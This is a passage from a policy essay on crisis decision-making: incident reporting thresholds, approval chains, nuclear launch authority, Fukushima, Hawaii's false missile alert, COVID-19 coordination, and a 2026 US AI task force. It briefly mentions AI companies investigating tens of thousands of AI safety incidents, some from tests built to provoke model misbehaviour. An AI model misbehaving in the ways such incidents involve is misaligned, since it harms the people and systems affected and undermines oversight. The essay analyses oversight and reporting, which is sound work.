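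These are good reasons to delay publication but much weaker reasons to delay privately telling the owner of the broken system, who needs the information to fix it and can help validate the facts. The two sides misunderstand each other partly because "reporting" can mean either publication or private notice. A rule could require a quick confidential notice and allow a later public one.

President Trump has preferred self-policing. In September he had the heads of the leading AI companies sign an agreement that he called "morally binding". Others in Washington want written rules. PYMNTS reports that a House Republican has introduced a bill to make AI firms report serious safety incidents. It also quotes a software trade association asking for a "formal process" around the release of new models. The association's complaint about improvised government decisions applies equally to a reporting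 duty that officials announce in response to a news story.

A harder objection is that governments could receive too many reports to spot the few that matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, according to News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. NORAD faced a similar problem, with rare serious alarms arriving among routine satellite detections.

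A reporting deadline that runs from discovery could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of billions of test and training runs, which no American law required at the time. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report. A reporting duty therefore probably needs a monitoring duty too, and monitoring is likely to cost companies far more than reporting.

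A needless private notice does little damage, so the threshold F / (F + M) is low, which suggests reporting when in doubt. The extra work falls mainly on the office that reads the reports. If a government office received 20,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each, it would need about 22 full-time staff. A national government could easily afford that, but Services Australia had a public mailbox that somebody opened once a day.

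## Obtaining authority to act

A timely warning can be useless if the person who receives it has to wait for permission to act. Once somebody at Services Australia had read OpenAI's email, the agency could repair its portal without asking anyone, but officials who face a larger danger often need approval. On September 11, the fighter pilots needed an order to fire, and it never reached them.

### What approval protects against and what it costs

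An authorisation chain protects the public against one person's mistake, panic or malice. It also lets other offices point out facts the first one did not know, and it makes a senior official answerable for acts that may kill people. But somebody has to find, brief and persuade every approver, which uses up the time available to respond. Approvers may also check less carefully if they know others will check after them.

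Suppose four people must approve an action in sequence, and each has a 90 percent chance of being reachable in time. The chance that all four approve in time is only 66 percent (0.9⁴), even if none objects. If each has a deputy who is equally likely to be reachable, a step fails only when both are unreachable, which happens 1 percent of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 96 percent of the time (0.99⁴).

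Mistaken approvals need a separate calculation. The table compares four rules, assuming each person has a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding to act when nobody should.

| Who can authorise the action | Chance of timely action when needed | Chance of wrongful action |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 1% |
| Either of two people | 99% | 1.99% |
| Both of two people | 81% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three people | 97% | 0.03% |

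Compared with relying on a single decision-maker, letting either of two people act makes delay less likely but roughly doubles the risk of a wrongful act. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. Requiring any two of three people to agree reduces both risks, but the government then has to train three people, keep them in contact and brief them all at once.

A deputy who may act only when the principal is out of reach adds little risk of error, because only one person can decide at any moment, but somebody has to judge whether the principal is out of reach.

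All these figures assume that one person's absence or mistake makes another's no more likely. That assumption often fails in emergencies. An earthquake that cuts off a minister will probably cut off the deputy too. People who look at the same faulty display make the same mistake, as the command posts could have done in November 1979. A second approver may also simply trust the first.

Suppose each person is still reachable 90 percent of the time, but half of each person's failures come from outages that cut everybody off at once. The four-person chain without deputies now works about 77 percent of the time, more often than before, because the failures overlap. The chain with deputies falls to 94 percent, and adding more deputies could not raise it above 95. Shared mistakes do more damage. If one mistake in ten has a cause that affects both people, about 0.1 percent of wrongful acts get through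 even when both must agree, ten times the figure in the table.

### The president and nuclear weapons

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and may consult advisers but does not need their agreement. To give the order, the president chooses an option and reads out a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit", which proves to the Pentagon that the order is genuine. Every later step takes at least two people. In an underground launch centre, two officers check the order against codes in a locked safe and must act together to launch. Normally a second centre must do the same before any missile leaves its silo. The officers check only that the order came from the president. They cannot judge whether the warning behind it was real, and they have a few minutes in Blair's timeline.

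In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to go off by accident or without such an order. Most measures that serve one aim weaken the other. A lock that needs a code from Washington will stop a rogue crew, but it will also stop a loyal crew if the capital has been destroyed and nobody can send the code.

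In the 1950s American leaders worried that a surprise attack might kill the president before he could order a response. President Eisenhower therefore authorised senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice known as pre-delegation. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified documents, writes that Eisenhower began in the mid-1950s with instructions for using nuclear weapons in air defence. He signed a further authorisation in May 1957 and approved the instructions to commanders in late 1959. The public learned of the instructions much later, through the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

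Eisenhower gave senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons. Planners thought they would most likely need it after a nuclear first strike that left the president unable to reach the Pentagon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The National Security Archive found in a record of Eisenhower's discussions that he did not want commanders to pass the authority further down without his specific approval. One set of instructions, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, told the commander to alert bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. This gave the president a chance to reverse a commander's decision if contact returned.

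Practice seems to have been looser. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who studied the Pacific forces around 1960, later wrote that Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. Felt had passed his authority on to subordinates, who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. If Ellsberg was right, routine radio blackouts met half of the condition almost every day, and a false report of an attack could have met the other half. Eisenhower had tried to prevent commanders from passing their authority down in this way.

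The documents suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions, and in 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed. No commander is known to have used the authority, but the arrangement has never been tested because no nuclear attack has cut off Washington.

### Should a second person have to agree?

Critics of the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons mostly worry about a launch that should not happen, because nothing in the formal procedure stops a president who is mistaken, ill or enraged. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, of Columbia University, proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first is valid, and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Some members of Congress would go further and forbid first use unless Congress has declared war.

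The case for a second approver is strongest when no attack is under way. A president who wants to strike first normally has hours or days, so there is time to try again if the defence secretary can't be reached. The drop from 90 to 81 percent in the table then hardly matters, and the second approver still protects against a wrongful launch.

The case for requiring a second approver is weaker when missiles are already on their way, because there is no time for a second attempt. The approver might be asleep, dead or undecided, and an enemy might gamble on that. Defenders of sole authority also say that voters chose the president, not the defence secretary, to make this decision. A president can dismiss a defence secretary who refuses, so the check could be weak just when the president is most determined. Reformers can meet some of these objections by applying the rule only to first use, but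 the rule would then give no protection against a false alarm, because a president who wrongly believes that an attack has begun would not think of the order as first use.

Officials have sometimes improvised a second approver. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in 1974, later said that in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency he had told commanders to check unusual orders with him. He had no legal power to insert himself into the chain of command, and nobody knows whether the commanders would have called him.

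### Becoming president for a few minutes

Whether a president needs a check depends partly on how people make decisions when they have only a few minutes. In *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*, Weiner (2020) doubted the usual assumption that leaders would weigh costs and benefits, because research on foreign policy and behaviour suggests that people under stress and uncertainty fall back on rules of thumb, past experience and emotion.

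Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit to test this. The participant becomes president and learns of incoming nuclear missiles. Advisers describe the situation and offer three options, with minutes left before the warheads destroy America's land-based missiles. The scene ends when a military aide displays the codes needed to order a launch.

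The main trials ran from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington, according to Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS). The programme's seminar notice describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations, so only the experiment could compare people under deliberately different conditions.

Most participants launched. While the trials were still going on, Kütt said that the great majority had picked one of the three options and that "only very few decided not to respond", as quoted in ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a repost of a Guardian article. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles says that two-thirds launched, even after warnings that the alarm might be false. That share is lower than Kütt's remark suggests, and it is not clear which trials each describes.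 Weiner attributes the launches to people reaching for familiar language and habits, which leads them to try to protect the missiles when they should be thinking about human survival.

The lower figure gives a rough idea of how much a second approver would help. If two people each had an independent two-thirds chance of choosing to launch, and both had to agree, they would launch 44 percent of the time. Three people would launch 30 percent of the time. Two people hearing the same advisers on the same conference call would agree to launch more often than two people deciding independently. A second approver would prevent some mistaken launches, but a country would be unwise to rely on one.

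The participants knew that nobody would die, and they had none of the briefings a president gets. Real stakes might make a president more cautious, or more frightened. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, which other researchers can use to check how participants reasoned.

A simpler reform would change the list of options. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which Weiner explicitly told some people that they could choose not to launch. They declined to launch more often than people who were shown only strikes with different death tolls. Some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths chose not to launch when told they could. Weiner infers that they had wanted a fourth option but had not thought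 to ask for it.

Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, found that adding an option can also increase support for using nuclear weapons. In autumn 2024 they asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win with some loss of soldiers' lives. When the only alternative to the ground war was a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million civilians, 27.6 percent preferred the strike. The researchers then added the option of a smaller nuclear strike that would kill 100,000, which one respondent called "kind of like a bargain". Support among the same people for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent.

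Among people first offered the smaller strike, adding the larger one barely changed total support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. So a longer list of options does not always make people more willing to launch. The danger comes from offering them a milder version of a strike they have already refused. That is uncomfortable for military planners, who offer limited strikes so that a president has an alternative to an all-out one.

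Slovic and colleagues conclude that authority over nuclear weapons should not rest with one person, and that every menu of options should include real non-nuclear ones. Their data support the second recommendation better than the first. Each respondent answered alone, online and without a deadline, so the experiment could not show whether two people deciding together choose more wisely. Two people who read the same menu might both find a nuclear option attractive.

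### Venting and cooling Unit 1 at Fukushima

Japan's plan for a nuclear accident relied on a much longer chain. The manager of the Fukushima Daiichi plant reported to the headquarters of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which dealt with the nuclear regulator, which informed the industry ministry and the prime minister's office. A response centre near the plant was meant to connect the government with the site. The earthquake on March 11, 2011 disabled much of this system at once. The centre lost power and communications, and TEPCO's chairman and president happened to be away from Tokyo.

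The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) concluded that the government, the regulator and TEPCO were all unprepared for an accident on this scale and had no clear boundaries between their roles. The prime minister's office was slow to declare an emergency. TEPCO reported at about 4:45 p.m. that it could not confirm that water was reaching two of the reactors, but the declaration did not come until 7:03 p.m.

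By midnight the pressure inside Unit 1's containment vessel had risen above its design limit. Staff needed to vent steam so that the vessel would not burst and pumps could push water in more easily. The steam was radioactive, and people still lived nearby.

| Time on March 12 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:06 a.m. | The plant manager, Masao Yoshida, tells staff to prepare to vent |
| About 1:30 a.m. | TEPCO has the government's consent |
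| 6:50 a.m. | The industry minister formally orders TEPCO to vent |
| 7:11 to 8:04 a.m. | Prime Minister Naoto Kan visits the plant |
| 9:04 a.m. | Workers leave for the valves, after hearing that nearby residents have gone |
| About 2:30 p.m. | Pressure falls, a sign that the vent has worked |
| 3:36 p.m. | Hydrogen explodes in the reactor building |

Getting consent took less than an hour and a half of the more than 14 hours between Yoshida's instruction and the fall in pressure. The rest had other causes. Without electricity, staff could not open the valves from the control room, so they had to study drawings and plan a route through a dark building where radiation was rising. One team turned back because its members' radiation dose was too high. Waiting for residents to leave was also reasonable at the time, since venting over a populated area would have done real harm.

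The chain did more damage by failing to pass on information. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that the prime minister's office, the regulator and TEPCO all understood that Unit 1 needed venting. TEPCO told the regulator that it was working on this, but the commission could not confirm that the news reached senior ministry officials or the prime minister's office. When hours passed without any venting, Kan's staff stopped trusting the company. They bypassed the planned route and phoned TEPCO's headquarters and the plant directly, and then Kan flew to the site.

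The commission harshly criticised Kan's intervention, finding that it took up the time and attention of the people handling the reactors and confused the line of command. TEPCO's headquarters, which should have been supporting the plant, passed on the wishes of the prime minister's office instead. The timetable does not show that the visit delayed the venting, though, because the workers were waiting for word that the residents had left, which came almost an hour after Kan's departure. The phone calls may have done more harm, because they went on for days and kept interrupting the few people who knew the state of the reactors.

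Kan had reason to bypass the chain of command, since he was getting almost no information through it. On March 15 he set up a joint response centre inside TEPCO's headquarters. The commission objected that the centre had no legal authority, but it put officials and engineers in one building, which the official plan had failed to do. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), a ten-year review by independent experts, found that the prime minister's office again lacked an effective command structure during COVID-19.

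The best-known act of disobedience came on March 12. Fresh water for Unit 1 had run out, and at 7:04 p.m. staff began pumping in seawater. In Tokyo, Kan and his advisers were still discussing whether seawater might restart a nuclear chain reaction. TEPCO's representative in the prime minister's office phoned Yoshida and told him to stop, because Kan had not yet approved. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumps to ignore the order he was about to give. He then announced over the video link to headquarters that the injection would stop, but the pumps kept running.

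Kan had not ordered a halt. The representative was guessing what the prime minister would want, and headquarters went along with him, even though a halt would stop the cooling of a melting reactor. This fits the parliamentary commission's description of TEPCO's management as "bureaucratic, lacking autonomy", which the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident quotes.

Yoshida's judgement was sound given what he knew. The reactor was already ruined, so seawater could do it little further harm, and F in the threshold F / (F + M) was close to zero. Stopping might have let the fuel melt through more of the containment. Continuing probably helped little, however, because much of the fuel had melted by then and much of the water went into bypasses in the piping.

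Yoshida's deception also misled his superiors for more than two months about what had happened to the reactor. In May TEPCO and the government told the public that the injection had stopped for 55 minutes, and opposition politicians attacked Kan for causing the interruption. TEPCO corrected the record a few days later, after Yoshida admitted that he had never stopped the pumps.

### Hawaii's missile alert

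In January 2018, one employee in Hawaii could send a missile warning to the whole state without anyone else's approval, and nobody had prepared a way to retract it. MPR News (2018) reports that the midnight shift supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started a surprise missile drill at 8:05 a.m. on January 13, during a shift change. He had told the incoming supervisor about it only minutes earlier. The incoming supervisor assumed the drill was for the midnight shift and was not in the room when it began.

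The drill opened with a recorded message that contained the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" and also "this is not a drill". One officer on the day shift sent a real alert to phones, radios and televisions. He later wrote that he had believed the threat was real, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The FCC could not interview him, so it could not judge whether he had believed this or had sent the live alert by accident, Maui Now reports.

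The table combines the timeline of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) with the governor's account to the Associated Press (2018).

| Time | Minutes after the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | 0 | The alert goes out |
| 8:09 | 2 | Governor David Ige learns that it is false |
| 8:10 | 3 | The state's military commander confirms with US Pacific Command that there has been no launch |
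| 8:13 | 6 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | 13 | The agency posts a notice on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | 17 | The governor passes on the Twitter notice |
| 8:45 | 38 | A correction reaches phones, radios and televisions |

The officials in charge knew within three minutes that the alert was false, so little of the delay came from judging the warning. The cancellation at 8:13 (8:12 according to the FCC, Courthouse News reported) only stopped the alert from reaching phones that had not yet received it. People already hiding in bathrooms and storm drains needed a new message, and the agency's checklist had no procedure for an all-clear.

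Staff therefore had to decide during the emergency what kind of message to send and how. According to the agency's timeline, it issued the correction after getting authorisation from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national alert system. FEMA said afterwards that Hawaii had not needed its approval. Like TEPCO's representative, the state's officials sought permission that nobody had required.

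The governor did not need anyone's permission to speak, but he was slow too. His staff ran his social media accounts, and he had to find his spokeswoman before they could post anything. He admitted that he had forgotten his Twitter password. Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, checked with officials and posted on Twitter that the alarm was false, a minute before the agency's own notice.

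Officials have good reason to be careful about issuing an all-clear, because telling people to leave their shelters when a missile is really coming would be worse than a needless alert. But the officials had already confirmed that nothing was on its way. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so it would have landed long before the official correction came out.

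The FCC proposed that more than one qualified person should check any alert that affects a large part of the population. McGinnis argues that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only one employee thought the missile was real. Requiring two people works best in cases like this, where their mistakes are independent. It would also have added little delay, because the second officer would have been sitting in the same room. If the recording had misled everyone on the shift, a second approval would not have helped. The recommendation to use clearer wording for tests addresses that danger.

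The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concludes that neither the alert nor the 38-minute delay would have occurred if Hawaii had put reasonable safeguards in place. That may be too confident about the alert, but it is hard to dispute for the delay, because a prepared message would have taken seconds to send. The FCC was also partly responsible, since its rules required states to plan how they would send emergency messages but did not specify procedures for preventing or correcting false ones.

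### When it helped to go around the chain

Yoshida and Gabbard both acted outside the chain of approval, and both probably did some good. Each had better information than the people who were supposed to approve their actions. Yoshida knew the state of his pumps, and Gabbard had checked the facts while the agency was still working out its procedure. Neither was taking a large risk of making things worse. If Gabbard had been wrong, people might have left shelter under a real missile, but her message was safe to send because she had checked first.

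The phone calls from Kan's office to the plant did harm because the callers knew less than the people they were calling, and each call took time from someone who was needed elsewhere. Felt's sub-delegation was dangerous because it gave more people the power to start a nuclear war, which nobody could have undone, on evidence that each of them would have had to judge alone and without contact with anyone senior.

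These few cases may make disobedience look better than it is, because officials who break a rule and turn out to be right, as Yoshida did in Japan, become famous, while failed disobedience usually appears in accident reports as human error. Yoshida's method would also have failed if Tokyo had had a good reason to stop the pumps. He had told his staff beforehand to ignore his order to stop them, and headquarters believed they had obeyed, so nobody there would have known to insist.

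## Coordinating agencies when none clearly leads

Yoshida could defy Tokyo because he controlled the pumps. In many emergencies nobody has that much control. One body has the data, another has the legal power, and a third has the equipment, so each needs something from the others before it can act. Interagency coordination means getting them to share information and follow one plan. Governments usually try to make this easier by naming a lead agency, which is formally responsible for directing the others in a given kind of emergency.

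A lead agency reduces the number of working relationships that coordination requires. If n agencies all deal directly with each other, they need n(n − 1)/2 relationships, or 45 for ten agencies. If nine of them deal only with the lead agency, they need nine. But everything then passes through one office, which may be slow, mistaken or short of staff. The advantage also disappears if the other agencies dispute who leads, or if the lead agency can advise them but cannot instruct them.

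COVID-19 was far less dangerous than an existential threat, but it is probably the best-documented case of these failures, because official reviews in the United States and the United Kingdom reconstructed what each government body did in the first weeks of 2020.

### One test for the whole United States

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) soon designed a test for it. The CDC planned to send kits to state and city laboratories, which would test patients near their homes.

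American hospital and university laboratories could normally offer tests they had developed themselves without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products. On February 4, the health secretary, Alex Azar, declared that the emergency justified using unapproved tests. The declaration was meant to speed up testing by letting the FDA authorise tests quickly, and the FDA authorised the CDC's kit the same day. But the FDA now expected every other laboratory to get an emergency authorisation before testing patients, which hospital and university laboratories would not otherwise have needed for their own tests.

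| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 4 | The FDA authorises the CDC's kit |
| About February 6 | The CDC starts shipping kits |
| About February 8 | The first laboratories report that the kit does not work |
| February 12 | The CDC acknowledges the problem in public |
| February 24 | The association of public health laboratories asks the FDA to let its members use their own tests |
| February 26 | The FDA agrees that laboratories may leave out the faulty component |
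| February 29 | The FDA lets qualified laboratories start testing before it has reviewed their applications |

The CDC's test kit had three parts, each of which looked for a different stretch of the virus's genetic material. In many laboratories the third part gave a positive result on samples that contained no virus. In a 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues at the CDC examined the faulty batch and found that the third part had a design flaw and the first was contaminated. The health department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that weak internal controls at the CDC had led to the failure. NPR reported that a final check before shipping had suggested the kits might fail a third of the time, and that the CDC sent them out anyway.

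The remaining two parts were enough to detect the virus, but the FDA had authorised a kit with three, so laboratories could not drop the faulty one. The CDC first tried to make a replacement. The FDA agreed that the kit could be used without the third part two weeks after the CDC publicly admitted the problem. During that time, each agency was doing its own job and waiting for the other.

Laboratories that offered to help met the same problem. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed the FDA an application for his laboratory's test in February, and ProPublica reported that the agency also wanted a paper copy by post, with the files on a disk. Also in Seattle, Helen Chu's research team had thousands of nose swabs from a flu study. State and federal officials told her she could not test them for the coronavirus, partly because her laboratory was not certified for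 clinical testing. Her team began testing without approval on February 25, according to The New York Times, and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently. Like Yoshida, Chu had better information than the people whose permission she needed, though the patients had not agreed to this use of their samples.

South Korea did much better with a similar legal tool. Its health officials asked about twenty companies to develop tests at a meeting on January 27 and authorised the first test on February 4, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's kit. By the end of February, South Korea had tested tens of thousands of people, while the CDC had tested fewer than 500, not counting Americans evacuated from abroad.

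South Korea had many developers, but the FDA's approach left the United States with only one, a laboratory in Atlanta, which became a single point of failure. If each developer has a 70 percent chance of producing a working kit on time, the formula from the Polaris example gives a 99.8 percent chance that at least one of five independent developers succeeds.

The FDA had reason to be cautious, since a test that misses infections falsely reassures contagious people. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without prior review. Many were inaccurate, and in May it started requiring applications. The February 29 rule was a reasonable middle course because it relied on laboratories already qualified to run complex tests. The FDA did not need three weeks of experience with broken kits to issue it.

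Working kits would not have solved everything, because the CDC was also restricting tests mostly to people who had been in China or near a known case. Doctors in Sacramento waited days to get a test for a woman who met neither condition. When she tested positive on February 26, she became the first known American case with no traceable source.

### Who was in charge

The White House created a coronavirus task force on January 29 and made Azar its chair. The list of members the White House published that day did not include the FDA commissioner, whose agency decided which tests Americans could use. On February 26 President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge. In mid-March FEMA, the federal emergency agency, took over running the federal response, the second change of leadership in seven weeks. No single official had the job of coordinating testing across the agencies until about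 March 12, more than a month after the first kits failed.

In a 2021 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described confusion over who was in charge of Americans flown home from Wuhan. When the first plane landed at a military base in California, the three parts of the health department involved had not agreed whether the flight was an evacuation or a repatriation, which determined which plan applied and who led. One passenger tried to leave the base before the CDC had issued a quarantine order, so the county had to issue its own. GAO found that the confusion had put passengers, staff and nearby residents at risk. All three parts of the department answered to Health Secretary Azar, who could have settled the question if anyone had brought it to him.

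In January 2022 GAO added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of government activities at high risk of failure. One reason was a record of unclear roles going back more than a decade.

### A British plan for influenza

Britain's "lead government department" model assigns each risk to one ministry, and on paper the health department led on pandemics. The Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, was meant to oversee the whole system.

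The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), described the bodies responsible for planning as "labyrinthine". It found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, since its main strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. Planners assumed that a new flu would spread whatever anyone did, so the strategy concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. It included little about slowing an epidemic by testing, tracing and isolating people, and nothing about ordering everyone to stay at home. Planners had considered other new diseases, but their worst case for those was a few hundred deaths.

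The plan therefore failed in the way Allison's routines model predicts. Officials had a programme for flu, which they had rehearsed in 2016, and a separate one for small outbreaks of deadlier diseases. They had none for a disease that was as infectious as flu, far more lethal, and still slow enough to hold back. The Inquiry found that the government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy once the pandemic arrived.

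Having a lead department may have made the gaps in Britain's pandemic planning harder to notice, because other offices could assume that the health department was dealing with them. Helen MacNamara, then deputy head of the civil service, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2023 about a conversation she had with a Cabinet Office official on March 13, 2020. He said he had heard for years that there was a complete plan for a pandemic and had now discovered that there was none. By then the virus had been in Britain for at least six weeks.

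The Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and putting the Cabinet Office in charge instead. But the Cabinet Office has few epidemiologists, and departments have less reason to prepare if they know it will take over in a crisis. In its January 2025 response, the government gave the centre of government a stronger role in the largest emergencies but kept departments responsible for most risks.

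### The lost weeks

The Inquiry's second report, *Core decision-making and political governance* (November 2025), called February 2020 a "lost month". The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on January 30, and Britain confirmed its first cases the next day. The health secretary had chaired a January 24 meeting of COBR, the committee of ministers and officials that handles emergencies, but Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair it until March 2. The Inquiry found little sign that anyone briefed him on the virus during the mid-February school holiday.

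| Date in 2020 | What the British government did |
|---|---|
| March 12 | Asked people with symptoms to stay at home for a week, and stopped testing and tracing outside hospitals |
| March 13 to 15 | Concluded that the epidemic was further advanced than it had thought and would overwhelm hospitals |
| March 16 | Advised everyone to avoid non-essential contact |
| March 20 | Closed schools, pubs and restaurants |
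| March 23 | Ordered people to stay at home |

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gave a consensus view to ministers, who made the decisions and told the public that they were following the science. But scientific evidence could not settle how many deaths to accept in exchange for how much disruption, and the Inquiry found that ministers never gave the scientists clear objectives. The scientists were also slow to examine measures that they thought no British government would adopt. Neil Ferguson, a modeller who took part in SAGE, later said that its members had believed a Chinese-style lockdown was impossible in Europe until Italy imposed one.

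Ministers and their advisers each waited for the other to raise the possibility of a lockdown. A worry that the public would tire of restrictions also encouraged delay, though the Inquiry found that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science.

Better structures would not have been enough. On September 21, 2020, SAGE recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown to stop a second wave, but England's second lockdown did not begin until November 5, more than six weeks later. By September, Johnson was leading the decision-making himself, with daily data and the experience of spring. Unclear responsibility contributed a lot to the February delay, but in the autumn the person responsible had the advice and hesitated. Krasner's warning against blaming bureaucracy for leaders' choices also applies here.

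### What a week of delay costs

If cases double every T days, waiting d days multiplies them by

2^(d/T)

| Cases double every | One day's delay | One week's delay | Three weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.3 times | 5 times | 128 times |
| 5 days | 1.1 times | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| 7 days | 1.1 times | 2 times | 8 times |

The last column covers roughly the time between the failure of the American test kits and the FDA's new rule. Nobody knows how fast the virus was spreading in the United States that February, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Working tests alone would not have stopped the growth, but officials could not see how the virus was spreading without them.

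In mid-March, SAGE's members thought that British cases were doubling every five or six days. Pellis and colleagues, in a study of the early spread in Europe, estimated about three days. If cases double every five and a half days, they grow 2.4-fold during a week spent waiting for better data, and if they double every three days, they grow fivefold. The advice therefore made the effect of a week's delay on cases look about half as large as it was. Death counts could not correct the estimate quickly, because people who die of COVID-19 do so about three weeks after they catch it.

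Infections also take longer to fall than to rise. Suppose they double every three days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it. One extra week of growth is 2.3 doublings, which take 2.3 halvings, or nearly five weeks, to undo. Under these assumptions, a government that locks down a week earlier could also reopen much sooner, which weakens the argument that delay protects the economy.

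The Inquiry estimated that a lockdown on March 16 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to July 1, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The figure comes from modelling at Imperial College London, published by Knock and colleagues in 2021. They fitted a model to data on hospital admissions, deaths and infections, including separate data for care homes, then reran it with the lockdown a week earlier. Estimated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 percent range of 15,900 to 38,400. That range is about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths below the central estimate of 48,600.

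A fivefold difference would have meant an 80 percent reduction. The model gives a reduction of about half because people had already begun to keep apart after the advice of March 16, which slowed the epidemic's growth in its last week. Halving deaths implies a doubling time of about seven and a half days in that week. In a similar calculation for China, Lai and colleagues (2020) found that acting a week earlier would have cut cases by 66 percent, and two weeks earlier by 86 percent, which fits a doubling time of between four and five days.

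The Imperial estimate assumes that an order on March 16 would have changed behaviour as much as the real one did a week later. Official figures showed 55 deaths in Britain by March 16 and 335 by March 23, and people who had seen fewer deaths might have complied less. The estimate also counts deaths only up to the summer. Fewer infections in spring would have left more people without immunity in the autumn, so some of the 23,000 might have died later, though vaccination, which began that December, would have protected many of them.

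Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from dates of death to dates of infection and concluded that fatal infections were probably already falling before March 23. If so, voluntary changes and the milder measures had caused much of the fall, and a stay-at-home order a week earlier would have had less effect than the Imperial model implies. His method depends on the assumed time between infection and death, and it does not separate care homes, where the epidemic peaked later, from everywhere else. But his result supports another of the Inquiry's conclusions, that milder restrictions introduced early enough might have made the full lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

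These critics all dispute how much an earlier lockdown would have helped. Whether or not they are right, the easiest mistakes to avoid came in February, when tests, tracing and clear responsibility would have required few resources. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated that imposing the same American measures a week earlier would have prevented roughly 32,000 of the deaths recorded by May 3.

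### Who leads on AI in Washington

A government facing an AI emergency today would similarly have to work out who leads. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

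Clayton's ordinary job is a precedent for his similar role on AI. Congress created the post in 2004, on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, because intelligence agencies had not combined what each of them knew. The director coordinates agencies that mostly sit inside other departments, and has limited power to overrule their heads.

The White House's AI task force held its first meeting on October 15, 2026. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group adopted a charter, which started its 120-day term. The term therefore ends on February 12, 2027. Members divided the work among themselves, according to CNA.

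| Task | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents, and the response to them | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers |
| Carrying out the companies' safety accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
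| A study of AI risks | David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's first AI adviser |

Sacks's study will come from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology and covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, is an outside adviser.

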